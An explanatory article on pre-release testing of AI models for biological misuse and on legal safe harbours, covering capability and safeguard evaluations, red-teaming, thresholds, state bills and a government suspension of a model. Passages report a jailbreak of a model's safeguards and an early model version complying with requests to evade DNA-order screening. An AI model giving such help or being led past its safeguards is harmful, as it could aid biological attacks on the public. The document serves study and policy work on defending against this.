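# Pre-release safety testing of AI for biological misuse, and legal safe harbours for developers who pass

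## What pre-release testing for biological misuse consists of

Pre-release testing for biological misuse checks whether an AI model would help someone cause a disease outbreak or another biological harm, and it takes place before the public can use the model. Developers do most of this testing, sometimes with outside specialists, and publish part of the results in a system card, the document that accompanies a release. The practice is recent, and a list of public evaluations from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, goes back only to 2023. Governments have so far mostly demanded disclosure and have not prescribed particular technical measures (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, master's thesis, Tsinghua University).

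### Two kinds of model, and two kinds of user to worry about

A general-purpose model, such as a chatbot or an agent, handles many tasks, including biology. A biological AI model is a specialised model trained on biological data, for instance to predict or design proteins or genomes. The Hindustan Times reported in *Silicon meets DNA* that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria.

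Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) is the source of the usual distinction between the dangers of language models and those of biological AI models, which he called biological design tools. He argued that language models lower the barrier to misuse by explaining, planning and troubleshooting for people who lack training. Biological design tools, in his view, raise the ceiling, because they could let an already sophisticated group make something worse than it could have made alone. His historical example of the barrier was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect whose biological programme failed even though it had a virologist with a doctorate and access to relevant protocols. Sandbrink thought the most likely reason for one of its failures was a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that written protocols leave out. He was unsure whether instructions from a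 language model could make up for that lack.

The distinction between helping novices and extending experts remains useful, but it no longer corresponds neatly to the two kinds of model. Developers now test general-purpose models for both dangers, and Sandbrink himself expected language models to raise the ceiling on harm eventually, once they could do research on their own. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the model's results on a sequence-design task also attempted by 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market in machine learning for biology. Anthropic concluded that the model matched the best of them.

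### From the end of training to the last test

Testers of a newly trained general-purpose model usually start with the version developers call "helpful-only", which lacks the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. They do this because a refusal would prevent them from seeing what the model could have done.

Two OpenAI products that share the same parameters, GPT-6 Astra and the life-sciences version GPT-Rosalind-6, show the size of that effect. On one test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and got 63.3% right, while Rosalind refused 9.4% and got 78.3% right, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, which brought Rosalind to 85.0%. This score is deliberately pessimistic, since the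 model would presumably have got some of the refused questions wrong.

The company runs capability evaluations with the safeguards off. These test what a model, or a system built on it, can do on specified tasks. Many are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can usually grade and testers can repeat on the next model. Zhang describes two well-known benchmarks. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on research skills such as reading figures, and the Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, written by virologists, about the know-how needed for laboratory work. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on Anthropic's version of the virology test, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts.

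Scores like that leave little for a question-and-answer test to measure, and newer evaluations more closely resemble actual research tasks. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) highlights three that OpenAI reported for GPT-6.2. In Bio-Probe, built by OpenAI, the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 results that academics had not yet made public, so the model could not have seen the answers in training. EUREKA-Bench, also built by OpenAI, tests whether the model can develop new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology. An evaluation by Sequitur Research measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow on harmless organisms the model can carry out on its own.

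A model's capability score depends on how hard evaluators try to draw out its best performance (elicitation) and on the exact model version, settings, tools and safeguards tested (configuration). According to Infobae, OpenAI lowered one of Astra's published biology scores from 61.6% to 59.2% in October 2026 because Astra had access to web search during the test and the comparison models did not.

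In its overview of the *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, which is working on common methods for these tests, NTI explains the limits of such a score. A low score helps to rule out a capability only if the test was sensitive to it and the testers got the model to perform at its best. A high score on a knowledge test may be weak evidence of danger if people are still held back by a lack of materials, hands-on expertise or laboratory capacity.

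Next the company adds its protections and tests those. A safeguard evaluation is a test of whether refusals, filters, access limits and other controls prevent harmful help. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an unusually full picture of one, from an outside biosecurity organisation:

| Date (2026) | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio receives access to the model |
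| 30 October | It delivers preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated candidates for launch |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |

SecureBio tested the same model with different safeguards switched on. With the external filters off, an early version rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. SecureBio told OpenAI, which sent an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the public would probably not have encountered the weakness. Still, one layer of protection was much weaker than it should have been, and outside testers found this at least eleven days before launch.

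A good result in a safeguard evaluation is evidence about the controls in the configuration tested, but the underlying model may still have the dangerous capability. The result also may not hold for long. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), which follows models after release with a set of 542 prompts, found that the share of harmless questions one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57% in early November. Capability results matter much more if the company plans an open-weight release, in which anyone can download, run and modify the model's parameters, because users can remove the safeguards and the company cannot take the model back.

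Benchmarks cover only what their designers thought to ask, so the company also brings in red-teamers, experts who act as attackers and adapt to the model's responses. They can test a model with safeguards, to see whether the safeguards hold, or without them, to see how much help the model gives. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic mostly had them test without safeguards. Its experts developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its contribution from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might offer). The biologists' median rating was 2. Among the chemists, two found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it 0, which suggests that the results depend heavily on who takes part.

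Sometimes the company goes further and runs an uplift study, which compares what people achieve with and without an AI model. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises one by Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute did not credit any of the six other developers it assessed with such a trial, although the Frontier Model Forum lists controlled studies by OpenAI and Meta from 2024. Uplift studies are rare partly because of their cost. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that the company may skip them for models that do not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, because the result is unlikely to change its assessment.

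An uplift study comes closest to measuring whether a model would help someone cause biological harm, but its results are specific to the participants, tasks, time and tools involved. Small studies can also easily miss real effects. By a standard power calculation, a trial with nine people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large. A study that scores written plans also doesn't test whether participants could turn them into a weapon.

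None of the three kinds of evaluation directly measures biological risk, as NTI stresses. Inferring risk from a result requires specifying who the attacker is, what access they have and how they would get from an idea to harm, and then showing that the model removes an obstacle on that path or makes the outcome worse.

### Thresholds and the decision

The company then compares the scores, ratings and transcripts with a threshold, which is a level of capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or withholds release. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, from the Frontier Model Forum, reviews other ways to set a threshold. A developer can measure the computing power used in training, which is easy to do but a poor guide to danger. It can estimate the probability and severity of harm, which is what matters but is very hard to do. Or it can define a specific attack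 scenario and assess how much the model would contribute.

Most developers judge a model by its capability and use much the same threshold, which is whether the model would significantly help people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have. Nobody has defined "significantly", and companies have differed on which resources to compare the model with. As of May 2025, Anthropic used the online resources of 2023 and OpenAI used the tools of 2021. A fixed year keeps the standard from shifting as search engines and rival models improve, but the comparison becomes less realistic over time.

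Anthropic now uses two thresholds that follow the distinction between novices and experts. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to make a novel weapon with such potential. The company found it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed CB-1, and treated it as though it had. It decided that the model had not crossed CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an independent assessment, concludes that this decision rested mostly on the human red-teaming. The more consequential of the two findings therefore depended mostly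 on expert judgment, and experts in such an exercise can disagree as widely as the chemists did.

The company then decides whether to release the model, add protections first, restrict it to certain users or hold it back. Anthropic released the same model as Claude Fable 5.1 for everyone, with high-risk biology blocked, and as Mythos 5.1 for vetted users, with some of those blocks relaxed. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6 exceeded the company's "High" capability mark on three of four biological evaluations, after the adjustment for refusals, and OpenAI released it only to organisations it approves. Giving vetted users capabilities withheld from the public is known as trusted access. In both cases, crossing a threshold changed the terms of release but did not prevent it, and the company both set the threshold and judged whether the model had met it. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose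 AI Models under the EU AI Act* recommends that developers tie each threshold to a named response, which would at least let outsiders check whether developers responded as promised.

### Safe harbours, exhaustive testing and the policy record

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects, fully or in part, a party that has met a stated standard. Under US copyright law, for example, a website that hosts users' videos owes no damages for a pirated film a user uploads if it removes the film promptly after the owner complains and meets certain other conditions. An AI safe harbour would give a developer some similar protection for passing a test.

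Exhaustive testing is meant to cover every way a model could contribute to harm. A person can try all 1,000 combinations of a three-dial padlock, but a chatbot has too many possible inputs to try them all. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>80</sup> twenty-word prompts, most of them nonsense, and real conversations run much longer.

Government involvement began in July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House that included testing their systems for biosecurity and other risks before release, partly through independent experts. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, under which developers of the most powerful models had to report their safety-test results to the federal government. The duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing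 operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. The order set no pass mark and gave no agency the power to stop a release. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 companies agreed to publish the safety policies from which today's thresholds come. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending the federal reporting duty.

### What should follow from a test

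There are three main positions on future policy. Some people argue that a developer whose model passes recognised tests should get legal protection if somebody later misuses the model. Others want to make testing compulsory and let a public authority block the release of a model that fails; Sandbrink called for mandatory pre-release evaluation in 2023. A third group would keep testing voluntary and rely more on safeguards to catch what the tests miss.

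Much of the disagreement is about whether tests can show a model to be safe at all, whether their results predict what people can do in a laboratory, and whether anyone can test safeguards well enough to justify a release. These questions matter because legal protection for developers who pass and a power to block models that fail are both hard to justify unless the results are good evidence about safety. People also disagree about which models and harms the tests should cover, who should run them, and how far evaluators could agree on a common standard.

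## The case for legal protection after passing recognised tests

Supporters of a safe harbour propose an exchange of pre-release testing for legal protection, which would work in four steps:

1. A public body writes a standard that specifies which dangerous capabilities to test for and which safeguards a model needs.
2. That body, or another one, accredits testers who have shown that they can apply the standard.
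3. An accredited tester examines the model and issues a certificate if the model meets the standard.
4. A statute or a court gives the certificate some effect in a lawsuit.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth step, because a certificate's legal effect can range from complete immunity to one more fact for a jury to weigh. Stronger protection gives developers more reason to seek a certificate, but leaves victims worse off if the tester was wrong.

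### What developers risk in court now

The best-known legal protection for American technology companies is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. In *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI*, a submission to the White House from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero (2025) doubt that it covers chatbots, since a chatbot composes its own answers. They rely on a remark Justice Neil Gorsuch made while questioning a lawyer in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a 2023 Supreme Court case about YouTube's recommendations. The Court did not rule on Section 230 in that case, so the remark is weak authority even if the reasoning is plausible.

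Without Section 230, developers face ordinary tort law, under which injured people can claim compensation. Citing a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, Hopkins and colleagues list three kinds of claim a developer might face after a biological attack: negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care; products liability, which covers defective products; and public nuisance, which is unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as its health. A company that ignored the industry's best practices would be especially exposed to such claims.

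Victims would still have a hard case to make. They would have to prove that the model contributed to the attack and overcome the company's argument that the attacker alone was responsible, and a certificate would not settle either point.

A start-up or university group that can't afford the biological evaluations large companies run may look careless by comparison. Hopkins and colleagues see this as a reason to have a public standard, so that small developers know how much testing is enough.

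### Regulatory markets and the two biosecurity proposals

Hopkins and colleagues trace the idea of certification by private bodies to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Hadfield and Clark argued that legislatures lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI, and that letting the industry regulate itself would not make it accountable to the public. They wanted governments to set the outcomes regulation should achieve and to license private regulators, who would compete to find the best methods. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators.

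The American proposals that followed mostly made certification voluntary instead of compulsory. Developers therefore need a reason to pay for it, and the proposals offer them legal protection.

Under the Johns Hopkins proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing centre, would first write biosecurity standards for capability evaluations and safeguards, after public consultation. A federal laboratory-accreditation programme would then approve outside testers, who would certify companies that met the standards. CAISI currently runs its own evaluations, but Hopkins and colleagues doubt that it could test many models without delaying their release. They also want Congress to override a narrow set of state AI laws on national security matters such as biosecurity.

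This plan would not need a new liability rule. Hopkins and colleagues expect courts to accept a certificate as strong evidence that a company followed best practice, which they think would effectively shield it from claims. That may be too optimistic, because American courts usually treat compliance with a standard as evidence of care but can still find that the standard demanded too little. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although most owners did not then supply them.

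SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* proposes that the federal government require independent biological evaluations of any model it buys or uses, and offer liability protection to developers that submit to testing and address the risks it identifies. SecureBio notes that developers now often decide what outside evaluators may test and have no duty to act on the findings. A safe harbour for developers that "test early and act on the results" would give them a reason to find and reduce risks before release.

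Without the condition, a developer could commission a thorough test, ignore the results and still claim protection. SecureBio has an interest in the outcome, since it evaluates models and would presumably get more work if testing brought legal benefits.

### How California's SB 813 changed

California's SB 813 went through three forms of protection in eighteen months. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February 2025 on an unrelated subject, then replaced the text with an AI bill in March. *Senate Bill No. 813* (California Legislature, 2025) would have had the state attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. Each organisation would have had to submit a plan for dealing with risks, including biological threats.

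The March text made certification an affirmative defence, meaning that it would defeat a claim if the defendant proved it, even if all the claimant's allegations were true. A defendant would have escaped liability for personal injury or property damage by showing that one of these organisations had certified the model "at the time of the plaintiff's injuries". The only exception was for intentional misconduct. In the bill's findings, its supporters argued that legal protection would encourage investment and reward companies that took more care. They also thought specialised private bodies could update standards faster than government agencies.

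The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), called the proposed protection near-total immunity. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The defence also protected businesses that merely used a certified model, which gave them an incentive not to look for problems.

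McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), under the May version a court would presume that the developer of a certified model had exercised reasonable care, unless the claimant produced admissible evidence that the court found contrary to that presumption.

This was a much bigger retreat than it may appear, because people who sue for negligence in California already have to prove that the defendant was careless. If any credible evidence of carelessness was enough to remove the presumption, the presumption gave developers little they didn't already have. The Appropriations Committee's staff even thought it might encourage more lawsuits and make them more complicated.

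The bill digests collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators then dropped the presumption altogether when they rebuilt the bill around a state AI commission and "independent verification organizations". These are outside auditors that the state designates as competent to assess AI risks. The Senate passed that version on 27 January 2026, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813*. Legislators later removed the commission too and gave its role to the existing Government Operations Agency.

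Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the enacted text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that someone has performed an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. The law does not require developers to hire an auditor, and failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself make a developer liable. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating auditors.

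The provision refers to any completed audit, whatever its result, so victims could use an unfavourable one against a developer. It also adds little to existing law. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the 2025 bill, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that courts could already consider whether a company had followed reasonable standards. SB 813 now mainly concerns who is competent to audit AI, and it gives developers only a small advantage in court.

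### Virginia and Connecticut

Virginia considered licensing such auditors but settled for a study. In January 2026, a state senate committee proposed a version of the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) that would have had the state's information technology agency license them but gave developers no liability protection. Delegate Cliff Hayes told Radio IQ (*Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia*, 2026) that he turned his similar bill into a study because an executive order by President Trump put $1.48 billion of the state's federal broadband money at risk.

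The resulting act, printed in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), directs a legislative commission to study whether a framework for independent verification is feasible. The commission must consider whether anyone can measure the risks, which standards already exist and what the scheme would cost. The act does not require it to consider legal protection for developers. The legislature budgeted $25,000 for the work, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), and set a deadline of 1 November 2026.

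Speaking to Radio IQ in October, Hayes promised AI regulation in the 2027 session (*Delegate*, 2026). He expected it to cover chatbots, children's online safety and privacy, and did not mention independent verification.

Connecticut's legislature approved a pilot in May 2026. According to a summary by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), the pilot allows the state's consumer protection department to approve up to five verifying organisations and provides for an evaluation of the programme. Fathom (2026), an advocacy group that sponsored SB 813 and backed the Virginia law, claims that verified companies will get "evidentiary support" in litigation. That would make Connecticut's approach closer to California's final law than to the original California version.

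### Ohio's cybersecurity law and the EU's presumption

A stronger safe harbour already exists in another field. Ohio Revised Code's *Safe harbor requirements* (2018) took effect on 2 November 2018 and gives businesses an affirmative defence to tort claims that poor security led to a data breach. To use it, a business must create, maintain and comply with a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. The rest of the chapter, Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, accepts several frameworks, including ones from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the International Organization for Standardization. The requirements depend on the size of the business, the sensitivity of the data, the cost of security tools and the resources available. Adjusting requirements in this way would help small AI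 developers, although a small company can release a model that is just as dangerous as a large company's.

Ohio's data-breach law recognises security frameworks and gives a legal defence to businesses that meet them, but it has no accredited tester or certificate. A business has to prove in court that it met the requirements. Hunton Andrews Kurth expected this to be difficult, in *New Ohio Law Creates Safe Harbor for Certain Breach-Related Claims*, because many of the frameworks are general and rarely come with formal certification. The law firm also noted that the defence does not apply to claims for breach of contract or violation of a statute. The law is a useful model for drafting an AI safe harbour, but its existence does not show that it has made anybody's data safer.

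The EU offers a different kind of protection, called a presumption of conformity, to developers that meet a recognised standard. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, test them adversarially and reduce the risks they find. If a developer complies with a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, regulators presume that it has met its duties under the article to the extent that the standard covers them. Until such a standard is published, developers can rely on an approved code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Developers that use neither must show the Commission that they have another adequate means of complying.

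The EU presumption therefore helps a developer with regulators, but under Article 55 it does not determine whether an injured person gets compensation. The presumption also rewards compliance with duties that are already compulsory, whereas the American proposals offer legal protection to attract volunteers.

### One lawsuit under five rules

Suppose an accredited tester certifies a chatbot in March. In June a man gets help from it with a biological attack that makes 40 people ill. The victims sue the developer for negligence and prove that the chatbot's help contributed to the attack. In one version, the developer had no sign of a problem. In the other, an outside researcher had warned it in May about the weakness the attacker used, and managers had postponed the repair until after a product launch.

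| Rule | No warning | Ignored warning |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity (SB 813, March 2025) | The developer wins by proving that the model had a valid certificate | The developer probably still wins, because carelessness is not intentional misconduct |
| Rebuttable presumption (SB 813, May 2025) | The developer wins unless the victims find other evidence of carelessness | The warning removes the presumption, and the jury decides |
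| Compliance as evidence (SB 813 as signed) | The jury considers the audit with the other evidence, and the developer has a good case | The jury weighs the audit against the warning, and the developer may well lose |
| Affirmative defence for an ongoing programme (Ohio's model) | The developer wins if it can prove that it kept to its programme | The delay may show that it did not, which would remove the defence |
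| Presumption of conformity (EU) | The developer has a good answer to the regulator, but the victims' claim continues | The same, and the regulator may find that the delay broke a duty the standard does not cover |

Only immunity is likely to protect the developer that ignored the warning from liability. The careful developer has a good chance of winning under every rule, including ordinary negligence law, because the victims must show that it was careless. For a careful company, the main benefit of the weaker forms of protection is therefore that a lawsuit becomes more predictable and perhaps cheaper to end.

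The result could change if the victims sued under products liability. Some such claims succeed even when the manufacturer took every reasonable precaution, so a presumption of reasonable care would not be a defence to them. The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have provided one, because it covered any claim for personal injury or property damage that did not involve intentional misconduct.

SecureBio's condition would probably deny protection to the developer that ignored the warning, but this depends on how it is drafted. The warning came from an outside researcher after the test, so a court might not count it as a test result. A well-drafted rule would cover any serious weakness the developer learns about, whatever the source.

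The timing rule in the early versions of SB 813 creates another difficulty. Protection depended on whether the model was certified when the victims were injured. A biological attack could take months to prepare, so an attacker might get help from a model that was uncertified at the time but certified before anyone fell ill, and the developer would be protected. Conversely, a developer whose model was certified when the attacker used it would lose protection if a tester withdrew the certificate before the attack. It would make more sense for protection to depend on whether the model was certified when the attacker used it.

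### Shopping for an easy certifier

Developers that pay for their own certificates have a reason to look for the least demanding tester. Hopkins and colleagues, who support outside testing, raised this objection to SB 813. Under the 2025 text, each certifying organisation wrote its own plan, and the attorney general could reject a plan but not modify it. Staff at the California Senate Judiciary Committee predicted a "race to the bottom" in which certifiers would lower their standards to win clients. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, thought only a handful of organisations, including itself, were qualified.

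The final law addresses part of the problem. It allows auditors to charge market rates but forbids payment that depends on the result, and it requires the state to consider auditors' independence and expertise. BSA, a software industry association, still objected that the bill contained few objective minimum qualifications for auditors.

The Johns Hopkins proposal goes further by having every tester apply the same federal standard. Developers could then choose a tester for its lower price or faster test, but not for easier rules. They could probably still find a less thorough tester, because one that wants repeat business could follow the written procedure without trying very hard to draw out the model's best performance. To catch this, the accrediting body would have to retest some certified models itself.

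Virginia's abandoned licensing bill had a harsher remedy. It would have revoked an auditor's licence if a model the auditor had verified caused material harm of the kind verification was supposed to prevent. This would give auditors a reason to be careful, but it is poorly suited to biological catastrophes, which are so rare that a careless auditor could work for many years without losing its licence. The penalty would also come only after the harm had happened.

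### Standards that go out of date

Ohio gives businesses a year to conform to a revised cybersecurity framework. That is a long time in AI, where a standard written for one generation of models might not cover what the next can do. SecureBio's tracking also showed that a model's behaviour can change after release, so a certificate may no longer describe the model accurately.

Several draft bills tried to keep tests and certificates from going out of date. The 2025 versions of SB 813 required certifiers to say how long a certificate would last and which updates would require a new one. They also let the attorney general drop a certifier whose methods had become obsolete. Virginia's Senate Bill 384 let auditors change their methods once they had notified the state, which then had 180 days to object. This would allow tests to keep up with new models, but an auditor could also use a weaker test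 for months before anyone stopped it.

A certificate that covers one configuration and expires after a short period would solve much of the problem for models that a company runs on its own servers, but it would work less well for open-weight models, because copies stay in use after the certificate expires. Legislators would have to decide whether the developer remains protected when somebody misuses an old copy. Continued protection would leave victims without a claim over a model that testers now consider unsafe, while ending it would make the developer responsible for copies it can no longer control.

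### Less reason to do more than the test requires

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff thought immunity would lead to a "check-the-box" approach to safety. A company that can be sued for carelessness has a financial reason to keep looking for problems, including ones that no test covers. A certificate that guarantees immunity removes most of that reason.

Supporters can reply that liability may also discourage companies from testing for dangerous capabilities. A test that finds one creates a document that victims' lawyers could later show to a jury, so a cautious legal department might prefer not to run it. This worry is plausible, but it is hard to say how much testing the fear of lawsuits prevents. The largest developers already test their models and publish many unfavourable results without any safe harbour. Protection seems more likely to change the behaviour of smaller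 companies, which do less testing, although for many of them the cost of testing may be a bigger obstacle than the legal risk.

The objection applies most strongly to immunity and much less to the alternatives. If a certificate is only evidence of care, a company that ignores a known problem could still lose in court, so it has a reason to stay alert. But the certificate is also less valuable to the company, which may decide the test isn't worth paying for. SecureBio's condition is a reasonable compromise, because a developer could earn substantial protection but would keep it only by fixing the problems it found. Courts would have to decide whether a fix was adequate, which would restore some of the uncertainty developers want to avoid.

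### Harm too large for any developer to pay for

Liability deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, counting deaths and lasting illness as well as lost output. No AI developer could pay that much in damages. A company that caused a pandemic would go bankrupt, and most of its victims would get little or nothing even if the law let them sue.

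Supporters of a safe harbour can argue that if the threat of a lawsuit cannot fully deter the worst outcomes, giving up part of that threat sacrifices less protection than it seems to, and precautions before release may do more good. This argument is less persuasive for smaller attacks, such as the hypothetical one with 40 victims, where a large developer could easily pay and immunity would deprive injured people of compensation.

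One answer is to make insurance a condition of protection. American nuclear law similarly limits what reactor operators owe, in return for their buying private insurance and contributing to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together these provide roughly $16 billion. That would cover many kinds of accident, but it is about a thousandth of the pandemic estimate, so taxpayers and victims would still bear nearly all the cost of the worst case.

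The size of the possible harm is a good reason to test models before release, but a weaker reason to reward developers who volunteer for testing, because a government that considers the tests important enough could require them.

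## The case for compulsory testing with power to block a release

*AI and biosecurity*, by Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, proposed compulsory testing for a small group of biological AI models in *Science* in August 2024. Under the proposal, Congress would give a federal agency the authority to send these models to an independent evaluation before release, and to impose safety measures if necessary. Anita Cicero, one of the ten authors, later co-wrote the Johns Hopkins certification plan, so people can support both compulsory tests and a role for private certifiers.

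Developers of biological models had already signed a public statement promising to test for dangerous capabilities. Bloomfield and colleagues welcomed the statement but thought it inadequate, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, few model developers know much about biosecurity, and the field has no standard way to assess the risk. They pointed out that society does not rely on scientists' promises alone to protect volunteers in medical experiments or to keep live Ebola virus inside a laboratory.

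Their proposal was deliberately narrow. It covered models trained on very large amounts of biological data with more than about 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and models that used less computation but learned from especially sensitive data that few people can obtain. They thought controlling a much wider range of AI research would probably do more harm than good. They doubted that the models of 2024 could contribute much to a new pandemic pathogen, but wanted a system in place before any model could.

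### Why the developer should not have the last word

The same reasoning applies to general-purpose models. An infectious disease developed with a model's help can reach people who never used the model and had no say in its release. Nobody can undo a pandemic, and the developer could pay for only a tiny part of the damage. Recalling a defective car works because most of the cars have not yet hurt anyone, but recalling a model would do little once an outbreak had begun.

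The developer also has a financial interest in the decision. It earns revenue as soon as it releases a model and may lose customers to a rival if it waits, while most of the harm from a mistake would fall on other people. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI both limited some biological capabilities to vetted users, presumably at some commercial cost. The conflict of interest matters most when the decision depends on expert judgment, as it did with Mythos 5.1.

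Voluntary commitments are also easy to change. In the April 2025 version of its safety policy, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, although it promised to announce any change. A company facing competition has an understandable reason to want that option, but it allows the least careful developer to weaken other developers' precautions. A rule binding all developers would prevent this.

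The argument also depends on tests being able to identify a dangerous model, though they can be less reliable than a safe harbour would require. If a model performs a dangerous task in a test, that shows it is capable of the task, but if it does not, the testers may only have lacked skill. A power to block can therefore be useful even if tests catch only some dangerous models. A high score on a written test would still not justify a ban by itself.

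### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government has already forced a company to withdraw a model, using laws not written for that purpose. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using them. Anthropic could not identify foreign users in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to SecureBio, the department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

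The government was worried about cybersecurity, not biology. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) gives the fullest account. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, and the export controls followed.

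Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had reviewed a demonstration of the jailbreak and found that it exposed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped Anthropic attack the safeguards for thousands of hours. None had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a very broad range of forbidden help. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but its account raises the question of how serious a weakness must be before the government may withdraw a model, which more testing would not have answered.

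Officials had no settled view of what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted. They first told *WIRED* that it would have to guarantee that nobody could circumvent the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. On 26 June the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which Reuters saw, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity (The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*). Anthropic added a safeguard against the jailbreak, but neither side detailed the technical changes behind the decision,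 according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

Critics objected mainly to the lack of rules. A legal technology firm with developers in Canada sued the government, and four House members from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the order. Dean Ball, who had been the main author of the Trump administration's AI plan and was about to join OpenAI, complained that the government's approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret".

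In this episode, officials already had enough power to shut down a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Opponents of a power to block can cite the episode as a warning about how officials would use one, but a statute could have required the officials to give reasons, meet a deadline and defend the decision in court. The statute would also have needed to define what kind of weakness justifies a suspension, because the government took part in testing Fable 5 and the dispute still happened.

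SecureBio expects a similar dispute over biology to be harder to resolve. A tester can show directly that a model has broken into a computer system, whereas evidence of biological danger would probably build up gradually, and officials would have to decide when to act.

### Two ways to give government the power

Congress could require developers to wait for a review before releasing a model, or it could let them release when they like and give officials the power to stop a dangerous model. A required review gives the government time to find a problem before the public has access. Relying on the power to stop a model causes less delay, but officials have to notice the danger and act quickly.

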